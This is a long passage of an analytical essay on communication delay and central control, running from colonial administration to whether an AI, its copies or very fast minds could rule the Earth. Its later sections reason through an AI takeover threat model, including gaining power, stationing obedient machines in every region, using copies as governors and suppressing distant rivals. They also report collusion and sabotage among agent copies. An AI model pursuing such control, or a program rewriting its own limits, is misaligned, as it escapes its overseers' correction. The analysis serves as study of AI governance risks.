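If travel times had stayed as they were in 1820, by this estimate 404 fewer counties (24 per cent) would have had a federal employee in the first years of the twentieth century. The growth in federal presence was concentrated in taxation, where a dishonest officer could understate the value of goods that nobody in Washington would see. Faster travel did not significantly affect the presence of the War, Navy and Interior departments.

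The result for Southerners fits the same explanation. After the Civil War, Washington had reason to distrust people from the former Confederate states, and it employed few of them relative to their numbers. It employed more of them where it could easily check on them. This pattern did not exist before the war. Staff who shared a surname with a colleague were also more common in counties that were harder to reach.

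The findings on where the government was present are firmer than those on its staff. The findings on staff turnover, surnames and Southerners apply only to counties that already had federal officials, which are not a random selection. Mastrorocco and Teso call the surname evidence suggestive, and surnames are a rough guide to who is related to whom. The result for managers is based on job titles, so it cannot show how much the managers could decide for themselves.

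### Why closer supervision can mean more delegation

Washington placed more managers in the counties it could reach most easily, which is surprising because ministers who received quicker news might be expected to take more decisions themselves. The earlier garrison example helps explain this. In that example, the ruler should delegate once his news is older than a threshold that depends on the gap between the governor's goals and his own. Better contact brings fresher news, which reduces the need to delegate, but it also lets the ruler catch an agent who follows his own interests. This narrows the gap and makes delegation less risky.

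The same governor wants 100 men too many, and his threshold is four months. If the news is three months old, the ruler decides for himself. A railway then halves the age of the news to six weeks, and regular inspections cut the excess the governor dares to take to 50 men. The threshold is proportional to the square of this excess, so it falls to one month. Because the news is still older than that, the ruler now does better to let the governor decide, even though the news is fresher. If the railway had sped up the news without bringing inspectors, the ruler would have kept the decision.

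Mastrorocco and Teso use the number of managers in each office to test whether faster travel mainly helped experts in Washington solve local problems or mainly allowed closer supervision. If the main benefit had been expert help, offices near a fast line would have needed fewer managers of their own. They had more, which points to closer supervision. Mastrorocco and Teso acknowledge that both may have played a part.

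All these results are based on railways. The main estimates include no measure of the telegraph, though wires often followed the tracks and may account for part of the effect. A train carries inspectors, account books and replacement officials as well as letters, so it shortens both the enforcement delay and the message delay. A cable shortens only the message delay. The American evidence therefore doesn't show that a cable alone would have made a governor in Ceylon or Natal safer to trust with decisions.

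### What a cable could not carry

Telegrams were expensive. In 1868 the governor of Ceylon sent two that cost more than ten and more than twenty-one pounds, and the standard message had twenty words. Fletcher thinks the price mattered little to officials, since the colony's treasury paid it, and that the work involved mattered more. In 1858 a telegraph superintendent complained about a 623-word news bulletin sent from Galle to Colombo. Clerks took about two hours to prepare it, two to signal it and two more to copy it out. By the time newspapers could print it, the coach carrying the full letters and papers would have nearly reached Colombo.

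Longer telegrams were possible. The chairman of a cable company once sent the governor a royal address of 1,317 words, in twenty-nine parts, but he was using his own company's cable. Everyone else had to keep telegrams short, and they usually left out the explanation. A minister could learn of a crisis within hours but still wait weeks for an account full enough to judge the governor's response.

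London's account of events in a colony usually came from the governor. In March 1883 Catholics and Buddhists fought in the Kotahena district of Colombo. Three days later the governor telegraphed that the town was quiet and that false stories about insults to Christian symbols had caused the riot. London got the news quickly, but only in his version. His letter repeated the explanation, and an official commission made it the accepted one. The government never tried any Catholic, because the evidence would also have implicated Buddhists. Buddhist leaders took their complaint to London.

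During a cholera outbreak in 1877, the governor sent London several telegrams about the number of Indian labourers arriving on the island. In Fletcher's reading, the governor played down the disease because he wanted to keep the labour and win approval for a railway. A colonial secretary 5,500 miles away could do nothing about the cholera or the riot. Fletcher thinks many such telegrams served to show London that the governor was alert and in charge.

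In the earlier model of punishment, cutting the delay before dismissal from two years to one month would lower the salary needed to keep an official honest from 22 per cent of what he could steal to under 1 per cent. But most of those two years was spent discovering the theft, and the telegraph speeds discovery only if someone other than the thief uses it to report the theft.

Such people did exist, and the telegraph gave them more reach. Headrick explains that the cable companies could not survive on government business alone, so they opened their lines to merchants and newspapers. *The Times* had called Frere's message an ultimatum while his minister was still hoping for peace. Yet the press was not fully independent of the officials it reported on. Reuters, which carried nearly all the news between India and the outside world, had close ties with the British and Indian governments and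 took a subsidy from them.

Even with a telegraph, soldiers still had to travel by sea. When Parliament debated Frere's conduct on 27 March 1879, two months after Isandlwana, Zulus were still surrounding a British force under Colonel Pearson at Eshowe. By Mure's figures, a cable would have brought news of the defeat to London about two weeks sooner, but reinforcements would still have needed a month or more to reach Natal. Communication could also be slow over short distances. At Kotahena, the police had no telegraph within the city and had to send a man on horseback to fetch the troops.

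## Does near-instant communication on Earth remove the limit for an AI?

In 1884 a telegram between London and Ceylon could take most of a day. An AI that governed the Earth today could question its most distant subordinate and receive an answer in about 0.2 seconds. If the AI thought about as fast as a human, very few of its decisions would be so urgent that the signal arrived too late, whether it was directing copies of itself, other AI systems, machines or people. A much faster mind is a different case because it would experience the same delay as longer.

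### Decisions that still cannot wait

The table divides the 0.2-second round trip by rough response times for five matters.

| Matter to decide | Response time | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop a bank panic like the one in Ceylon | 1 day | about 0.000002 |
| Whether to fire at a missile 20 seconds away | 20 seconds | 0.01 |
| When to brake for a pedestrian | 1 second | 0.2 |
| How to keep a walking robot upright | 0.01 seconds | 20 |
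| Whether to trade on a price change that rivals can also see | 0.0001 seconds or less | 2,000 or more |

Real networks are somewhat slower because cables rarely take the shortest route and the equipment along them adds delay. But even a one-second round trip would make no difference to the bank panic.

For an AI that thinks at human speed, deliberation usually takes longer than the signal. If it needs ten seconds to assess the missile, the message takes up only 2 per cent of the total time, so a faster cable would hardly help. It would do better to decide in advance when to fire and issue a conditional order, like the one that accompanied the Treaty of Ghent.

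The robot and the trade each need a local controller. Letting a controller in the robot's leg handle balance carries little political risk, because it cannot plot against the ruler. An automated weapon is more dangerous, because it could start a war by mistake before the ruler could stop it.

A cut or jammed link is the most serious exception, because the delay then lasts as long as the break. If a province loses contact for three days, the delay ratio for a bank panic there rises to 3. A rebel or an enemy, unlike a storm, would break the link when the centre most needed to give orders. The centre therefore has to give somebody in each province the authority to act alone.

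Sending forces to enforce an order also still takes much longer than sending the order. An aeroplane needs about 22 hours to reach the far side of the Earth, roughly 800,000 times as long as a signal, so the AI would have reason to keep obedient machines in every region.

### What fast messages leave in place

In the earlier garrison example, the ruler did better to delegate once his news was more than four months old. If reporting, deciding and acting took only an hour, his typical error would be about 2 men, compared with the governor's 100, so by this model he should hardly ever delegate. Yet firms have had telephones for more than a century and still delegate a great deal, partly because their managers have limited time, which the model leaves out.

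An AI that spent one minute on each decision and never rested could settle 1,440 matters a day. If 10,000 officials each referred ten matters a day, it would get to about one in seventy. Philip II also fell behind with his paperwork because he was sent more matters than he could decide.

The AI could read summaries instead, but whoever writes them decides what to leave out, as the governor of Ceylon did after the Kotahena riot. It could use cameras and account books to bypass a biased official, but these would produce far more than one mind could read. Some local knowledge is never recorded. A foreman may know which pump fails in wet weather and never have thought to write it down.

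Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, argue that easier communication moves decisions up to the center, while easier access to information moves them down to subordinates. Ambassadors once had almost the power of viceroys, but became spokesmen for ministers at home as communication improved. Nurses can now treat ailments that once needed a doctor because they have better access to information.

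In their model, a firm trains its workers to solve the most common problems, and they pass the rest up to a manager. Let F be the share of problems that a worker can solve. Let h be the share of a manager's time that one worker would take up by asking about everything. The number of workers one manager can support is then

s = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − F))

With h at 0.25 and F at 0.8, the manager can support 20 workers. If better communication halves h, the manager could support 40. But asking the manager now takes less time, while training is no easier, so the firm has a reason to train its workers less. If F falls to 0.6, the manager again supports 20 workers and makes twice as many of their decisions as at first. If learning becomes easier instead, F rises and the workers decide more for themselves.

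To test this, Bloom and colleagues used interviews from 2006 with plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much the managers could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers matched the answers with a commercial survey of each firm's technology. Their measure of easy access to information was enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that combines a firm's records of orders, stocks, breakdowns and finances. Their measure of easy communication was an internal data network.

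Plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, and 0.19 less in firms with an internal network. The standard errors were about 0.09 and 0.10, so the network result is only just distinguishable from zero. If the two technologies had only made it easier for plants to coordinate, both should have increased autonomy.

Firms that were already centralised may have been more likely to buy networks, so Bloom and colleagues looked for outside influences on what firms bought. Firms nearer to Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier is based, were more likely to have ERP, and firms in countries with expensive data lines were less likely to have networks. Estimates based on these differences had the same signs as the original ones but were much larger. However, distance and line prices predicted purchases only weakly,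 so the direction of the two effects is better established than their size.

The model implies that an AI ruler with a fast network would make more decisions centrally, until it had no attention left for more. Greater local knowledge would shift decisions back to the local level, and the quickest way to make the centre's knowledge available locally is to copy the AI.

### The case for copies

In an online debate about why nobody has ever taken over the world, one participant blamed slow communication, which made distant places hard to control and caused large empires to split. Another objected that Rome had held together an empire about 4,000 kilometres across for centuries. A third suggested that no ruler had ever solved the problem of unreliable agents well enough to govern beyond a couple of weeks' ride, and that copying oneself would probably be enough, at least for someone as exceptional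 as Napoleon. An AI could send copies of itself instead of relying, as Napoleon did, on marshals and relatives with ambitions of their own.

If a copy has exactly the ruler's goals, the goal gap b in the garrison model is zero, and so is the delegation threshold b² ÷ σ². The ruler then loses nothing by leaving a local matter to a copy that sees the facts first and judges them correctly. Copies would also relieve the shortage of attention. If each decision takes a minute, seventy copies could settle in about a day the 100,000 matters that were too many for one.

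In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai cannot supervise 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on dashboards and filtered reports. Patel imagines an AI version of him whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and review every change to the software. Because the copies would share the original's goals, the firm would no longer have employees who pursue something other than its profit or lack the judgment to see what matters most.

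Patel also expects a central "mega-Sundar" to send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learn, through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal states or changes to its own stored parameters. A viceroy returning to Madrid could not merge his memory with the king's. Patel offers all this as speculation and is 25 per cent confident that it roughly describes such firms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made a similar assumption in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that a million copies of an AI would behave as one mind. He said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He meant this as a warning, because nobody yet knows how to choose the values of those minds.

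### The same weights, different conduct

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input, but they can still behave differently. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently. More importantly, the copies soon receive different inputs. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies teams in which every agent runs on the same model and works towards a shared goal, but each knows only what it has seen and what the others put in messages or shared files. If one copy spends a month in Lagos and another spends it in Lima, they could disagree about a joint budget even if both are loyal.

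Instructions can also give copies different goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of its Claude agents. In one, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first, and at most one could succeed. Across its experiments, Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. An AI ruler would routinely give its copies different jobs. It could tell them all to put the interests of the whole before their own tasks, but each copy would still have to judge what those interests required.

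When the stakes are lower and the agents can see the same situation, copies often agree without talking. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven language models on dividing up goals on a map. The agents had 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over who should take which goal. Copies of five of the models agreed on the first try in more than 90 per cent of conflicts, and copies of the best model agreed in 99 per cent. But teams using either of the two Llama models finished later on average than teams following a simple rule without a language model. At 99 per cent, a government facing 100,000 such conflicts a day would still have 1,000 disagreements to settle.

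Copies can also agree too readily. In an experiment that Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options drifted towards the same one, although they had no reward for agreeing. Copies could drift just as easily into a policy that the centre never chose.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, and finds that for some teams the number reaches a ceiling. A standard statistical formula shows why. If the errors of any two of n agents have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the team is worth

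n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at only 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten, and a million are worth hardly any more. The Spanish crown learned something from rival officials because they disliked one another and had different interests. Copies that share a blind spot would all send the centre the same mistaken report.

### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. Teams and single agents had the same tools and similar computing budgets, so each team had to divide its budget among its members. The results depended heavily on the task.

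| Task | Single agent's average score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 81% higher, with a central coordinator | 57% higher |
| Searching the web | 0.318 | 9% higher, with agents talking directly | 35% lower, with no contact |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 0.568 | 39% lower, with a coordinator and direct contact | 70% lower, with no contact |

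Planning is hard to divide among agents, whereas financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. A single agent crafted a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and placing the stones. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the first two jobs were unnecessary, and used up its budget on messages. By one estimate from the records of each run, errors spread about four times as much in teams whose agents had no contact with each other as in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. The models were of the GPT-5 generation and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

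Many studies that favour teams of agents give the team more computing than the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine studies for this. In one, a single answer was right 67 per cent of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. A vote on the five agents' first answers, without debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Across the nine studies, teams scored on average about 4 percentage points lower than single-agent methods that could draw several answers or use a comparable amount of computing.

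*PACE* also proves that agents who have all read the same material cannot create new information about the answer by talking. Talking may help them use the material better, but so could extra thinking by one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a related argument and finds that, on questions that require several linked steps, one agent does at least as well as a team with the same thinking budget. It predicts that teams will become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything it has to read.

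A world government would be in that position from the first day. Its copies in Lagos and Lima would see things that the centre had not seen and would not have time to read about. The experiments in which one agent can read everything are therefore weak evidence against using copies as governors, though they are better evidence against running a hundred copies at headquarters to discuss one report.

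### Teams of a thousand

Keeping one another informed becomes a burden in large teams. If every agent writes to every other, ten agents send 90 messages in each round and a thousand send 999,000. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that resource use grows with the square of the number of agents, while performance first rises and then falls. In a hierarchy, a thousand agents need only 999 links to the leader, but the leader again has limited attention to divide among them.

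Anthropic has shown that a large team of AI agents can work together on at least one very hard problem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier proof took dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. In early attempts at that proof, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The new team had a shared database in which agents claimed tasks and left notes. It also started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the earlier proof, so it did not have to find the whole plan itself.

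A proof suits a large team because a computer can check each part, however an agent found it. The lead did not have to trust its helpers or read all their work. A ruler has no such way to check a governor's report on a riot. Computer code falls in between. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) presents a test for coding agents that receive no news of one another's work. Their programs can each pass alone and still fail when combined. The joint campaign in the garrison model had the same difficulty.

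Agents can also organise themselves. *Agensh* (2026) put up to 1,024 agents to work on reproducing large programs without a fixed plan, and found that they developed standard procedures and specialised roles as their numbers grew. But roles can turn into bureaucracy. According to ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), fifty agents running on one model quickly formed hierarchies, appointed a "sole fertilizer operator" and asked permission for trivial actions. Their messages arrived almost at once, so the waiting came from how they had organised themselves. They never secured a lasting supply of food.

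Some work cannot go faster however many agents join in. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, find that teams obey laws that computer scientists worked out for networks of machines, and that centralised and decentralised teams have different weaknesses. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's. If a share q of a job has to happen in sequence, n workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

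1 ÷ (q + (1 − q) ÷ n)

If 5 per cent of a task must be done in sequence, a thousand agents can work at most 19.6 times as fast as one, and adding more agents can never raise that above 20 times. For example, a treaty that needs ten rounds of offers and replies still needs ten rounds even if a million copies of an AI are available to draft them.

Several of these failures may be temporary. Most teams so far have been made up of models that developers trained to work alone and then told to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models directly for teamwork. Better training could remove needless requests for permission, but a copy in Lima still wouldn't know news that only the copy in Lagos had seen.

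### Delay and world government

Communication delay would not prevent an AI running at human speed from governing the Earth, though whether any AI could do so is a broader question. The centre can exchange messages in time on nearly every matter, machines with fixed rules can handle the fastest ones, and copies of the AI can take over if a link fails for a few days. Even an imperfect copy should stay close to the centre's wishes for that long.

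Faster communication would not remove the other obstacles to an AI ruling the world. The AI would first have to gain power, and one participant in the online debate about world conquest compared history to strategy games, in which the other players unite against anyone close to winning. It would also need enough machines to compel obedience, or enough people willing to cooperate. Those people would still have their own goals, however faithful the AI's copies were, and could use the same fast networks to organise against it, as Indians did after the division of Bengal.

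Patel raises two further difficulties. First, a firm of copies may have no conflict of goals inside it, but its shareholders would know almost nothing about what it was doing, so the conflict between owners and managers would worsen. The humans who set up an AI government would be in the shareholders' position. Second, a firm learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are working, and competitors can replace it if they are not. A single world government would have no competitors, so a mistake that all its copies shared could last much longer.

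## Would much faster thinking bring the delay back?

Subjective delay, the wait for a message measured in thought, grows in proportion to a mind's speed. If a mind thinks s times as fast as a human, then

subjective delay = s × delay in ordinary time

The table applies the formula to round trips through fibre, at 200,000 km per second.

| Distance | Round trip | For a mind 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster | 1 billion times faster |
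|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, across a large building | 0.000001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 20 km, across a city | 0.0002 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 5,600 km, London to New York | 0.056 seconds | 56 seconds | 16 hours | 1.8 years |
| 20,000 km, to the far side of the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |

To a mind thinking a million times as fast as a human, a 0.2-second exchange with the far side of the world would seem longer than an exchange of telegrams between London and Bombay in 1870, but far shorter than any exchange of letters across an ocean. It would seem as long as the Spanish crown's wait of one to two years only if the mind thought roughly 160 to 320 million times as fast as a human.

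Nobody has built such a mind, so the large estimates of its speed come from comparing neurons with electronics. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), electronic components could work ten million times as fast as neurons but communicate only about two million times as fast. A mind that made full use of both speeds would have to be about a fifth as wide as a brain for a signal to cross it in the same number of processing steps.

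### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell's essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011) begins by comparing communication delay with the basic unit of human thought. Cannell sets this unit at about a millisecond, because a neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion units. New ideas arose locally much faster than they could travel, so cultures split and dialects grew into separate languages. A message now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, a few hundred units, and Cannell thinks cultures have begun to converge.

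If an electronic mind with a brain-like design needed about a thousand clock cycles for each thought, on chips running at billions of cycles a second, it would think about a million times as fast as a brain. It would experience a year every thirty seconds, and a distant website would seem to take a day or two to answer. By Cannell's measure, the delay would be about 100 million units, which he compares with the Roman Empire and the United States before its civil war.

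At a billion times human speed, light would travel only 30 centimetres in each subjective second. (The essay mistakenly gives 300.) A mind that made decisions from one up-to-date body of knowledge would need a core small enough to fit inside a desktop computer case. Cannell concludes that strong singletons, and even weaker systems such as global governments and modern markets, would be "unlikely or impossible" in such a world. Whole civilisations would form and play out their histories between one message and the next. He adds that Bostrom had named AI as a technology that might lead to a singleton but did not consider how fast it might think compared with the speed of light. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) does treat the speed of light as one of the constraints on reaching a singleton.

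Cannell's historical comparisons count against his conclusion. Rome and the early United States each kept a central government for a long time with delays like those he assigns to minds a million times faster than ours. He likens the world of minds a billion times faster to prehistory, but its longest round trip, 6.3 years, is only about three times the round trip between Madrid and Manila, and Spain ruled the Philippines for about three centuries. The comparison with Spain does suggest that a ruler who thought a billion times faster would have to govern as loosely as Spain did, or perhaps more loosely.

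### How fast minds would deal with distance

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's description of how the physical world would appear to a fast mind. An emulation, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, could think 10,000 times as fast as the original, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to fall towards the carpet for hours. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might live in a tiny body or a virtual world. Its surroundings would then keep pace with its thinking, but a message from another continent would arrive no sooner.

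Some minds might be enormous instead. Anders Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999) examines the physical limits on computers as large as planets. One of its designs is a sphere in which only the outermost 1.35 km computes or stores anything, and the interior consists of optical links between the parts.

Sandberg returned to the problem in a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. If all parts of a mind have to stay in step, a signal should be able to cross it within about one processing cycle. With t as the length of a cycle and c as the speed of light, the largest possible radius is

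R = c × t ÷ 2

For a cycle of a billionth of a second, R is 15 centimetres. For a sphere nearly as large as the Earth, t is 0.04 seconds, which allows 25 cycles a second. Cannell puts the human brain's decision cycles at between 3 and 33 a second. A single mind as large as the Earth, with all its parts synchronised, could therefore think no faster than about human speed.

Sandberg's way around this is to build the mind in layers. Small subsystems stay synchronized internally and exchange results more slowly, so the universe may seem to move at a convenient speed to the whole mind but seem frozen to its subsystems. But the whole then delegates all quick decisions to the subsystems, just as a king delegates to a viceroy. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), which considers computers spread around a star or black hole, suggests that delay may matter more than power in determining whether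 such a system is one intelligence or a looser federation.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects fast minds to gather in cities. Emulations, which he calls ems, would typically run at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a human reaction time of about a tenth of a second shrinks to a ten-thousandth, just long enough for light to go 15 km and back. Two ems could therefore meet comfortably in virtual reality only within 15 km of each other. Faster ems would take the city centres, although the very fastest would often be at the edges. Hanson nevertheless expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than they are today, because a ruler could run faster than the subjects and fill positions of trust with short-lived copies of itself. He and Cannell are describing different speeds. A ruler running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait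 of only about three minutes for an answer from the far side of the Earth.

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, written in about 2012, the engineer Keith Henson reached a conclusion close to Cannell's. He assumed that people can talk comfortably with a round-trip delay of up to two seconds. At a million times human speed, people in a conversation would have to be within 300 metres of each other. Henson pictured a community of up to 28 million minds on the surface of a sphere in the deep ocean, where water would cool them. Each further tenfold increase in speed would make the largest possible community a hundred times smaller.

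Hanson's reply, *Henson On Ems*, disputes both the speed and the link between conversation and culture. Running a mind a million times faster should cost about a million times more, so few could afford it. People also shared a culture when news took weeks to arrive, and they still have many cultures now that they can talk without delay. Hanson expects fast minds to form some kind of unit within the distance over which they can talk easily, and to have important dealings over longer distances as well. The history of empires supports him, since the Council of the Indies governed Peru without ever holding a conversation with officials in Lima.

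### Patience and bandwidth

Several of Cannell's readers objected that he had given machines a human weakness. They argued that an AI whose goals required an answer from far away could wait for it, and could slow its thinking until the wait seemed short. Another reader argued that how much a mind cares about the future should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, rather than on how fast it thinks. Someone replied in the same discussion that the real issue was economics, because investments at home would pay off much sooner than a distant expedition.

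The objections are right about impatience, but patience would not restore a ruler's control. Impatience was not why Philip II lost touch with Mexico. If an AI halves its thinking speed, it halves its subjective delay, but the message still arrives at the same moment and rebels in the province have just as long to act, so the delay ratio stays the same.

An AI may have other reasons to think slowly. Sandberg calculates that, with suitable hardware, slowing a computer to 3 per cent of its speed would cut its heat output a thousandfold. A computer cooled only by radiation could then have a radius of 470 km instead of 470 metres and do far more computing in total. A ruler with plenty of material and no fast rivals might prefer a huge, slow mind.

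Another objection was that Cannell had not separated delay from bandwidth. He calculated, for instance, how long it would take to send a whole mind of 10¹⁴ bytes across the Atlantic. At the cable capacity he gives for 2011, about 8 terabits a second, the transfer would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years for a mind a billion times faster than a human. With a hundred times the capacity, it would take one second, or 32 subjective years. But adding cables could not reduce a signal's travel time from London to New York below 0.028 seconds, almost eleven subjective months. An AI that needed to move a lot of knowledge could buy bandwidth or send a copy of itself ahead, then exchange only short messages, but these would still arrive late if events at the other end moved quickly enough.

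### What sets the response time?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, only the speed of their interaction changes. Among fast minds spread over the Earth, everything speeds up except the signals between them. If rival minds that think s times as fast as humans drive an event, the response time shrinks by a factor of s and the delay ratio grows by the same factor. If the event depends on construction, transport or human choices, the response time does not change.

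The examples below assume that all the minds involved think a million times as fast as a human and that the round trip takes 0.2 seconds.

| Event that the centre wants to prevent | What sets the pace | Response time | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival breaks into a computer network after what would be an hour's thought for a human | The rival's thinking | 0.0036 seconds | 56 |
| Conspirators in one building agree on a plan after what would be a month of human talks | Their thinking and talking | 2.6 seconds | 0.08 |
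| Hostile machines fly to the far side of the Earth | Aircraft | 22 hours | 0.000003 |
| A province builds a weapons factory | Construction | 6 months | 0.00000001 |

At this speed, rivals can escape the centre only in contests they can finish within about 2.3 days of their own time. At a billion times human speed, the conspirators would escape too, with a delay ratio of 77, but the aircraft and the factory would still be far too slow.

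The earlier garrison model, with its threshold of four months, gives a similar answer. If the soldiers are replaced with programs that guard a computer network, and attackers who think a million times as fast as humans change how many programs are needed, conditions change as much in ten seconds as they once did in four months. The centre's news is only about 0.2 seconds old, so the centre should still decide for itself. It should delegate only if the attackers think more than about 50 million times as fast as humans, assuming that its own deliberation takes almost no time.

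A ruler who thinks fast has an advantage in matters that develop slowly. While a province spends six months building a factory, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human has half a million subjective years to decide what to do. In well under a second, it could finish the consultations in England that Lord Dalhousie complained about. In Hutter's terms, speeding up the agent makes its decisions better reasoned, while speeding up the environment makes them better informed but less reasoned.

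Thinking quickly helps much less when a mind has to learn from the world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a sudden leap in physical technology would have to wait for experiments and for people to authorise each critical step. In one of its scenarios, the remaining tasks are so easy that even an agent choosing at random soon finds something useful, and greater intelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8. Both intelligence and experiments matter more when the tasks are hard. A fast-thinking ruler's enemies would face the same wait if they needed a new weapon.

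An AI that ruled only humans would therefore have little trouble with delay, however fast it thought. Delay would matter again if other fast minds lived far from the centre, as rivals or subordinates. A ruler could try to keep all such minds nearby, or forbid distant ones to run above a certain speed. If the limit were a thousand times human speed, a conspiracy that required an hour of human thought would take at least 3.6 seconds, long enough for the centre to intervene if it noticed. But a rebel's first move would be to break the speed limit, and a local program would have to catch it.

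Sending an army would seem slower still. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a 22-hour flight would seem to last about 2,500 years. Rebels on the far side of the Earth could not raise an army any faster than the ruler could send one, but they could do a great deal of planning before the ruler's army landed.

### Machines that trade

Trading programs already act faster than news can reach them from distant markets. The main American share exchanges run their computers in New Jersey, and the largest futures exchange runs its computers in Illinois, about 1,200 km away. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between them, so a round trip takes at least 8. If a program has a tenth of a millisecond to trade on a price change before its rivals do, the delay ratio is at least 80. Trading firms therefore place a program beside each exchange and let it trade without waiting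 for instructions. They limit what it may buy or lose, much as a ruler caps the size of a governor's garrison.

Much shorter distances also matter. Henson quotes Kevin Slavin, who described firms hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to put their computers near where the internet cables enter the city. Firms on Wall Street were eight microseconds behind them, the time light takes to travel 1.6 km through glass, and Slavin thought a five-microsecond lag was enough to make a firm lose. By his figures, a person takes 500,000 microseconds to click a mouse, so the programs were about 100,000 times as fast as a person at this narrow task.

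Share prices in New Jersey and futures prices in Illinois can differ for a few milliseconds before programs at both ends trade the difference away. Neither market has to control the other. This counts against Cannell's claim that very fast minds would have no modern markets. Markets can work this way because prices give traders most of the information they need from the other side, whereas a government that wanted one policy in both places would need them to agree before acting. The programs are also simple, and their owners can review the day's trades and switch the programs off. A trading program that could rewrite its own limits between two messages from its owner would be much more like the rebels in Cannell's world.

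### How fast are AI models in 2026?

Commercial language models in 2026 typically write roughly a hundred tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is about 75 words. Some models on specialised chips write more than a thousand tokens a second. People speak about two and a half words a second, so a typical model writes roughly 30 times as fast as a person talks, and the fastest models write several hundred times as fast. A model would need to produce more than three million tokens a second to write a million times as fast as a person talks.

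Words are only a rough measure of thought, and models read much faster than they write. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that current models can read several books in seconds. If that means three books of 80,000 words in ten seconds, a model reads about 5,000 words in the time a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth and return. A person would need about twenty minutes to read as much.

The signal delay in each exchange is about as long as a typical model takes to write 20 tokens, or 15 words. Suppose an AI agent writes 500 tokens before each step and then consults a centre on the far side of the Earth. The writing takes five seconds, and the signal adds 4 per cent. For a model that writes a thousand tokens a second, the signal adds 40 per cent, so an agent that consulted the centre at every step would be noticeably slower than one that decided alone. It could avoid most of that delay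 by asking about ten steps in a single exchange.

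## What does a delay of minutes or hours do within the solar system?

An AI agent on Earth can consult a centre on the far side of the planet in 0.2 seconds. On Mars, it would wait 6 to 44 minutes for an answer from Earth, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. Near Neptune, it would wait about eight hours. Nobody has yet governed people at such distances, but engineers have operated rovers on Mars since 1997, and researchers have delayed messages between crews and their controllers in more than a dozen experiments.

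### Driving a rover from Earth

Operators send a Mars rover its commands in advance rather than steering it with a joystick. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist*, a paper from the early years of the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, notes that the team sent practically all of a day's commands before the rover woke from its night-time rest, though outsiders often imagined operators sending commands several times a day.

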